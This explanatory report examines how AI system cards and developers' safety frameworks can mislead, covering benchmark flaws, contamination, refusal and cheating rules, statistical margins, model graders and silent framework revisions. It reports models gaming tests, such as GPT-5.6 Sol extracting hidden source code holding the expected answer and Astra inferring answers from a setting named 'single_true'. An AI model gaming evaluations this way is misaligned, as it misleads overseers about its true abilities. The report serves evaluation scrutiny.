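OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 percent of these problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a hidden test that accepted only one particular solution. In one problem, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features the model had not been asked to build.

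About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set, are flawed. If nobody could solve them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. The slowdown in scores that prompted the audit was therefore at least partly due to this limit. The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited only the ones that o3 had trouble with.

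The audit also found *contamination*, which means that a model was trained on test material and may recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one fix, including line numbers, from the problem's identification code alone. Contamination also hides faulty questions, because a model that remembers the required function name passes a test it would otherwise fail.

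OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some tests reject good code, and others accept incomplete code. The best models had scored 80.3 percent. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

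Safety tests have the same weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws made public after Astra's training cutoff.

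Contamination raises scores, so it doesn't undermine a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It does undermine good results on tests of behaviour, because a model that has trained on a set of attacks will look better defended than it is. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak attempts with an attacking system it had kept out of training, to see whether Astra's resistance would carry over to new attacks.

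Answers can also leak during the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a software setting whose name included "single_true", and OpenAI has since decided to retire the test. Internet access creates a similar problem, since a model that can search may find the answer.

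### The form of the answer

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. In April 2025, OpenAI used an early version of the test for o3, in a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Reed and colleagues report that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving such problems.

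SecureBio recommends a harder form, in which the model sees four to ten statements and must select every true one and no false ones, with no partial credit. In SecureBio's tests with this form, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

All-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences. Suppose every question had five statements and a model judged each one independently. To get 44 percent of questions fully right, it would need to judge 85 percent of the statements correctly, since 0.85^5 is about 0.44. To get 35 percent, it would need 81 percent. A four-point gap in accuracy on individual statements would therefore become a nine-point gap in the score. The harder form is better at telling similar models apart, but the nine points don't measure how much more help o3 would give someone in a laboratory.

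The answer format may not explain everything, either, because SecureBio changed some of the questions between the early version and the final one.

OpenAI has since adopted the harder form of the virology test, on which Astra scored 55.78 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. The o3 system card reports 59 percent, from the easier form, so an analyst who compared the two system cards without reading the test descriptions would see a fall from 59 to 56 percent instead of a rise.

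### Refusals, pooled attempts and cheating

The score also depends on how the developer counts refusals. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how behind making biological weapons. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 percent, and declined to answer some of the others fully. OpenAI also publishes a score that counts those refusals as correct, which comes to 90 percent. The company's warning level for this test is 80 percent, so Astra is below it on the first score and above it on the second. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give about 86 percent here.

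OpenAI's rule is cautious because a refusal can hide knowledge that a jailbreak would bring out. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper bound and applies its safeguards for dangerous biological ability accordingly. Another firm could count refusals as failures, publish 63 percent for the same answers and report that its model was below the threshold.

On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives credit for each of 16 milestones that the model reaches in any of five attempts at a software flaw. If one attempt ends in full control of the program, the flaw earns full marks. Astra's 100 percent is therefore a best-of-five result, comparable with Anthropic's average for Mythos 5.1 only if that average also pools attempts.

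The rule for cheating made the largest difference of all in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of programming task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

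| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR can measure reliably |

The usual rule of counting shortcuts as failures probably understates what Sol can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which were already few. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

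The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while 270 hours would be nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Anyone who cites that conclusion is therefore relying partly on OpenAI's own results.

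### The human experts behind the baseline

A human baseline is only useful if the people took the same test as the model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives an average human score of 40 percent on the single-answer form of the virology test. On the harder form, 36 virologists averaged 22.1 percent. A developer that compared a model's single-answer score with the 22.1 percent would greatly exaggerate the model's performance relative to the experts.

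Even careful readers find it hard to avoid comparing scores from different forms of a test. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added published ones to show what the card had left out. For virology, the only human scores they had came from a harder form of the test than the single-answer form Google used, as they say in a note.

Developers can also choose which human score to compare a model against. On the 60-question test of know-how, the o3 card reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, while the experts' "consensus", meaning their most common answer to each question, scored 80 percent. A group's consensus usually scores higher than most of its members. OpenAI uses the higher figure as its warning level. Astra's 63.33 percent would have just exceeded the lower figure without any adjustment for refusals.

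For ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI described 54 percent as the consensus score of 19 scientists in the o3 card and as the 80th-percentile score in the Astra card. Both descriptions could be true, but they refer to different measures, so an analyst should ask which one the 54 percent represents.

Baselines often come from very few people. For another of OpenAI's tests, 12 scientists set the warning level, again at the 80th percentile. With 12 people, that level depends on the second- and third-best performers, so replacing one expert could change it. Experts also rarely take the whole test. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, notes that it often gives each expert only a subset of the questions. On its hardest biology test, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered two questions.

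The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take human experts, as METR does for programming. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell at what task length the model would begin to fail.

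### What luck can do

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions or attempts, and a different batch would have given a different number. A *confidence interval* shows how far off the estimate could be. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the usual 95 percent interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the model's true rate. For a score near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 100/√n percentage points, where n is the number of questions, so it is about 10 points for 100 questions and 5 for 400.

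Astra scored 55.78 percent on 322 virology questions, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so luck can't explain its lead over the experts' 31 percent. Its result on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, is less certain. This was the only one of OpenAI's four tests of how much Astra could help novices on which it stayed below the warning level. It scored 45.37 percent after adjustment for refusals, and the warning level was 54 percent. The interval around that score runs from about 36 to 55 percent, so it just includes the warning level, which is itself an estimate from 19 people.

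o3 and o1 both scored 59 percent on the first test, but with 350 questions each, identical scores are compatible with a true gap of up to about seven points in either direction, so the test did not show that the models were equal. If they were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 44 and 35 percent on the harder form would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

Published margins can be far too narrow for judging a model's general ability. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0 percent ± 0.3 and doesn't define the ±. With 322 questions, the formula gives a margin of about 5.5 points. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, and the ± 0.3 almost certainly describes how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. That margin is right for someone who cares only about those 322 questions, but an analyst who wants to know how well the model troubleshoots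 virology in general needs the wider one. OpenAI warned in the o3 card that its own method captured only the variation between attempts and could make intervals "overly tight" for small tests.

The simple formula breaks down when a model never succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. The attempts formula helps here, since it puts the chance of n failures in a row at (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

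p = 3/n

When an attack fails in all n trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI ran o3 30 times against a simulated online shop's network, with no hints, and it never completed the attack. The true success rate could be as high as 10 percent, which would give an attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once in a dozen attempts. If a system card reports no successes without giving the number of attempts, an analyst can't calculate this bound.

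Small samples also make it hard to compare two models. AISI has a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". A newer snapshot of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in its first round, each completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, it is hard to tell whether the apparent doubling between snapshots reflects a real improvement.

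Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain the difference. It gives the probability that two equally good snapshots would split their 9 successes at least as unevenly as 6 and 3. There are 167,960 ways to place 9 successes among the 20 attempts, and 25,200 of them, or 15 percent, give 6 to the newer snapshot and 3 to the older. Adding the more lopsided splits, and the same splits in the older snapshot's favour, brings the total to 37 percent. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5 percent before they call a difference real. With ten attempts each, even 7 successes against 2 would not meet that threshold. If the true success rates were 60 and 30 percent, AISI would need about 50 attempts with each snapshot to have a good chance of showing the difference.

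A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the snapshots are equal, and AISI had other reasons to think the newer one was stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer snapshot completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each model completes, which gives more information about ability than a pass or fail result.

### When a model marks the answers

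A computer can mark multiple-choice answers exactly, but long written answers need a judge. Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model. For o3's long-form questions on biological weapons, OpenAI used its own o1-preview as the grader and checked the model's marks against those of one trusted biosecurity expert, adjusting the marking guide as it went. OpenAI didn't publish how often the model and the expert agreed. STREAM asks developers to describe the grading model and state whether they compared it with human or other graders.

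A grader's mistakes differ from bad luck because they don't average out. Suppose the grader accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. If the model's true score is p, the published score will be

a × p + b × (1 − p)

With a at 90 percent and b at 10 percent, a true score of 30 percent becomes 34 and a true score of 60 becomes 58, so two models that are 30 points apart appear to be 24 points apart. Running the test a hundred more times would narrow the margin of error without correcting the scores. A developer that has humans mark a sample of answers can estimate a and b and reverse the formula, but the correction may not carry over to a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

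The grader may also share mistakes with the model it grades. In one OpenAI test, models designed DNA sequences and another AI model, BPNet, scored them. OpenAI retired the test because it expected it to become harder to tell whether a model like Astra was getting better at biology or copying BPNet's errors. The same worry applies when a developer uses one of its own models to grade another, since the two may have learned the same false facts from the same data.

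Model graders can also catch things that fixed rules miss. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a second model checks whether an attack used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. OpenAI also had AI agents and engineers look for broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The engineers found 249 and the agents found 200, and they disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks in the set, and the agents in 4.1 percent. If AI graders are similarly lenient towards incomplete answers, they will tend to raise scores.

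When a developer changes its grader, its new scores also stop being comparable with its older ones. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in web browsers' code, could not reliably trace the cause of a crash, so it added an AI agent to do that for the Astra card. The older scores, in the GPT-5.6 Sol card, came from the public grader alone.

### Signs of trouble in the document

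An analyst can find many of these problems without access to the model or the test. One quick check is to multiply the score by the number of questions. Astra's 55.78 percent of 322 questions is 179.6 questions, and nobody can get six-tenths of a question right when there is no partial credit. The score must be an average of several runs, or else OpenAI left some questions out, and the analyst should look for a statement of which. Other signs take longer to check:

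| Sign in the system card | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| A new model scores the same as the old one, or close to the maximum | The test can no longer tell models apart, and real progress may be hidden |
| The answer format or number of questions differs from the test's original publication | The score doesn't belong beside other firms' scores or the published human baseline |
| The margin of error is much smaller than 100/√n points on a mid-range score | The margin covers repeat runs only, not the choice of questions |
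| The card mentions refusals or cheating but gives one score | The marking rule could have moved the result across a threshold |
| A test uses public material and the card doesn't discuss contamination | The model may have remembered the answers |
| A model graded the answers and the card gives no rate of agreement with humans | The score has an error of unknown size and direction |
| The card calls a score "expert level" without stating how many experts, or whether they sat the whole test | A few people, or a few questions each, may have set the level |

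Missing details are so common that they don't show that a particular developer was careless. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results, mostly from general tests of ability. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half the cases.

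If the analyst can ask the developer for only one thing, she should ask for the result of every attempt at every question, with refusals and suspected cheating marked. With these results she could recalculate the score under any of the rules above and work out her own margin of error, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the questions.

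## What the score was compared with

To draw a safety conclusion from a score, a developer describes the dangerous ability in words, picks a test result to treat as a sign of that ability, and has someone judge whether the sign is convincing. An analyst can find the result in the system card but needs the safety framework to learn what the developer compared it with.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the question needs a "deep dive", such as probing by experts or a laboratory study. The panel relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership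 makes the final decision on safeguards.

OpenAI doesn't state how many tests a model has to pass before the panel must act, so an analyst who knew only that GPT-6 Astra had exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests of how much it helps novices could not have predicted which label OpenAI would give it.

### Ruling a danger in or out

A test can rule a danger out if a model with the dangerous ability would almost certainly do well on it, because a poor score then suggests that the model lacks the ability. It can rule the danger in only if models without the ability would not do well on it. Many published benchmarks are suitable only for ruling dangers out. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot a virology experiment would be little help to someone growing a virus, but one that answers troubleshooting questions well might still fail to get a novice through months of laboratory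 work.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has the ability. Models that have it exceed the warning level 95 percent of the time, and models that lack it do so 60 percent of the time. If the model stays below the level, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it has the ability at

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 5 percent

If it exceeds the level, the same calculation gives about 40 percent. The low score is therefore strong evidence, while the high score is weak evidence. But if the developer made so little effort that even a capable model would exceed the level only 70 percent of the time, a low score would leave the chance at 24 percent, only slightly lower than before the test. OpenAI accepts this limit in its framework, where it treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

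### Three sets of thresholds

OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical opens an unprecedented new route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind mostly uses a single critical capability level for each danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Google wording below from version 3.0 of Google's framework.

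| Danger | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | CB-1: known weapons; CB-2: novel weapons | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
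| Hacking | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | No numbered level | One definition, without the numerical benchmarks of version 2.0 |
| AI research | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A sustained doubling of the pace of AI research | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

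The AI research thresholds are the easiest to compare because two of them contain numbers. If a firm's models tripled the pace of its research for half a year, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition, unless OpenAI judged that it already had a superhuman research agent. Whether it passed Google's threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. Version 2.0 of Google's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example.

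Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with what people could do using the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Stelling and colleagues report that Google assesses its critical levels relative to "widely available" models. If every rival's model already gave the same help, OpenAI would still count that help in full, while Google might not.

Even the harm that the firms want to prevent differs from the harm defined in the law. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at 50 people or $1 billion, so a model could pose a risk that the state wants to know about but that falls far short of OpenAI's definition.

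### One finding, three labels

Suppose a developer asks 80 people with basic training in biology to carry out a laboratory procedure that a weapon-maker would need. Half use the internet and the model, and the other half use the internet but no AI tools. Twelve of the 40 people with the model succeed, compared with eight without it. The model seems to have helped modestly.

These participants are "novices" under OpenAI's framework, which defines the term as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The internet-only group is a fair substitute for the 2021 baseline. But OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" assistance, and one procedure is only a small part of making a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group could reasonably rate the model High or order a deep dive. It would have no grounds for rating the model Critical, since nobody in the trial made anything novel and the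 model didn't do the work alone.

Anthropic's older ASL-3 rule, which covered known weapons, required significant help, so modest help with one step would not be enough. The trial has no bearing on novel weapons. Google would first have to decide whether the procedure belongs to one of its reference scenarios, and then whether widely available models would have helped as much. It could conclude that the model had passed an early-warning threshold but not the critical level.

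One trial could therefore produce "High" at OpenAI, "below CB-1" at Anthropic and "early warning" at Google without anyone making a mistake. An analyst who saw only the labels would think OpenAI had the most dangerous model.

The trial is also too small to be conclusive. It showed a gain of 10 points, but the margin-of-error formula, adapted to the difference between two groups, gives an interval from about 9 points worse to 29 points better. With this result, one firm could truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant help, and another that it could not rule out substantial help. The developer would need about 570 people in each group to narrow the margin to 5 points either way.

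### "Cannot rule out"

Developers sometimes deal with this kind of doubt by *precautionary classification*, treating a model as if it had reached a threshold because the evidence doesn't rule that out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It had classified earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

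OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards for that level. In August, OpenAI had not yet formally placed Astra at that level. It tightened security and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet the stronger controls. After further tests, it announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had linked Astra to the Critical level both times, but over those 25 days the evidence had gone from uncertain to a positive finding.

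These labels depend on how much doubt a firm will tolerate as well as on the model. Suppose two firms each believe there is a 20 percent chance that their model has crossed a threshold. If one firm applies the label when the chance is above 10 percent and the other only above 50 percent, the first will report the more alarming label for an equally capable model. A regulator who held that label against the firm would be penalizing it for being cautious.

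The label can also make later results less informative, because a firm that has already put the safeguards in place has less reason to pay for a larger trial that might show they were unnecessary. For each threshold, an analyst should therefore record whether the tests showed the ability, showed its absence or left the question open, separately from which safeguards the firm applied.

### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

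Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One of the four groups of criteria, risk analysis, covers thresholds.

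| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18 percent. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are largely a matter of choice. Of the four groups of criteria, risk analysis had the lowest best-practice score, at 39 percent, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

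Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less on putting numbers in their capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No developer stated what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. Without that figure in a framework, an outsider can't show that a firm misjudged a test result, only that she would have judged it differently.

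These scores measure written promises, so a firm with a detailed document would score well even if it ignored that document, and a careful firm with a short one would score badly. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark and acknowledge that their scores involve judgement. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

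### Why developers revise their thresholds

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework, explaining that they had played no part in its decisions. The "Medium" rating it had given its newest model two months earlier therefore has no equivalent in later system cards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because that risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. More generally, it argued that faster releases called for automated tests and that it had learned from a year of experience which risks to prioritise.

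Critics thought the revision weakened OpenAI's promises. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, objects that OpenAI doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could reply that its older models were too weak to need safeguards, while stronger ones will need safeguards that it can't fully specify in advance.

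The new framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Google added a provision in version 3.0 of its framework that lets it weigh its models' extra risk against that of competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues describe the danger that each firm's lower standard becomes the benchmark for the next.

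Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these frameworks, compares the old and new versions. Under version 2.2, if a model in training was as capable as one that required ASL-3 security measures, Anthropic would pause training until those measures were in place. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

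Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", alongside recommendations for the whole industry. One firm pausing does little to reduce the risk if its rivals carry on. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise Google and xAI for changing their frameworks without clear reasons, credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length. In practice, Anthropic now has to do less in response to the same test result when a competitor is close behind.

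OpenAI's definitions may change again. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. An analyst who finds "Critical" in a later card should check which version's definition applies.

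### Changes that developers did not announce

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted to know whether readers could learn about such revisions from what the developers published about them. He collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. He counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who was responsible for it, or what the developer would disclose. For each material change he checked whether the developer's own changelog or announcement identified it. He called a change "partially announced" if the developer named the general topic but not the direction or substance of the change. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that the developer left out entirely and P the number it partially announced, the two measures are

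strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

For the eight pairs with any published account, M was 392, S was 118 and P was 134, giving a strict rate of 64 percent and a lenient rate of 30 percent. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its changes. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but left out 58 of the 86 material changes by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. One of those 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one.

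OpenAI's 2025 changelog listed twelve items, though OpenAI had made 42 material changes. It omitted that smaller models derived from one below High would ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and that OpenAI had dropped a promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Mowshowitz had already warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete. Google removed the example of a doubling from its AI research threshold and described the change as part of an effort that had "sharpened" its definitions. By contrast, Google's next revision, version 3.1, had ten changes that strengthened existing commitments and six that weakened them.

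The study's most troubling result is that developers were more often silent about weakened commitments (70 percent on the strict measure) than about strengthened ones (52 percent). On the lenient measure the gap nearly disappears, at 33 percent to 30. Developers usually mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment, but they were less likely to make the change clear than when a commitment was strengthened. Zhu doesn't claim that they meant to hide anything, and changelog writers may care most about what they have added.

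The figures depend on how Zhu distinguished announced changes from partially announced ones. He designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and his only other coders were Claude models. On this distinction, two of those models agreed with him less often than researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions, although the main results changed by only a few points. No independent person has checked the coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the firms in the study.

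California requires a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the European code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that firms can do both without listing each changed commitment, and proposes that regulators require such a list. The exact wording matters more now that California can fine a firm for not following its own framework.

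Some commitments have also moved into other documents. OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties in May 2026. Anthropic moved its security audit commitments into a compliance document and has withdrawn that document's three earlier versions. Developers also altered nine files in Zhu's collection under the same address or version number, and two of the changes were material. An analyst should save a dated copy of the framework when she saves the system card, and compare it with the previous version herself.

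## What reviewers find when they compare published system cards

Several groups of researchers have compared system cards from different developers. Their comparisons can help show whether a detail missing from one card is one firm's lapse or common across the industry, which a reader can't tell from a single card. The researchers work from published documents and don't rerun the tests, so they can judge how well a developer explained a result but not whether the result is right.

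### Details that one developer gives and another omits

Reed and colleagues made the closest comparison of this kind in October 2025. They used the STREAM checklist to assess what the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed about each biological and chemical benchmark. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed. Some firms had published no card for their flagship models, and others had written too little about biology and chemistry to assess, so the sample shows the more open end of the industry. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. It appeared after the cards, so no developer had had the chance to follow it.

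Two of the researchers rated each benchmark separately, marking every criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied and writing down their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, a few by majority vote. For lack of time, only one researcher made the first assessment of Google's card. The researchers sent their ratings to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered the replies before finalizing the ratings.

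The researchers found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by at least one benchmark in the cards, and eight were met fully by at least one. Individual benchmarks met fewer criteria. In OpenAI's card, the test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, fully or in part, and the long written questions on biological weapons met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented benchmark met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. Each firm could improve its card a good deal by copying what its rivals already publish. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no human score for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

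No card met the other seven criteria. None of the developers published a sample question or a full description of its elicitation, or said what results would have led it to a different conclusion about the risk.

Sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reports a score on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Readers can't tell whether these questions require facts or a plan, so the score means little to them. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with its most dangerous details removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier study.

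Developers may find it hard to state in advance which results would change their risk assessment. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI set indicative thresholds for its own use, but neither explained how the results would combine to raise or lower the overall rating. Reed and colleagues accept that a firm may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together. They ask only that it publish a list, which it could revise later, of results that would indicate a higher risk than it expects.

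Google's system card reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests, but it gave no human scores for them. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Even without the mismatched virology comparison, the human scores make the model look very different from how it looks in the card.

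The Future of Life Institute covers more firms in less depth. For its index of AI companies, it compiled a sheet in November 2025 that records what eight developers disclosed about tests for four kinds of danger:

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Automated AI research | Scheming and deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
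| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned, no details | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Model version only | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | No | No | No |

The institute recorded that Z.ai had run its final safety tests on the released version, but found nothing about what those tests were.

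Many entries marked "yes" cover different practices. Anthropic's safety levels covered chemical weapons, but the institute recorded no chemical tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic or anyone else. Google and xAI both used SecureBio's virology test, but Google had its model pick a single answer and xAI used only the text. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic used a hard subset and OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems. Google left two tests out of RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research, because of security concerns about giving the model internet access.

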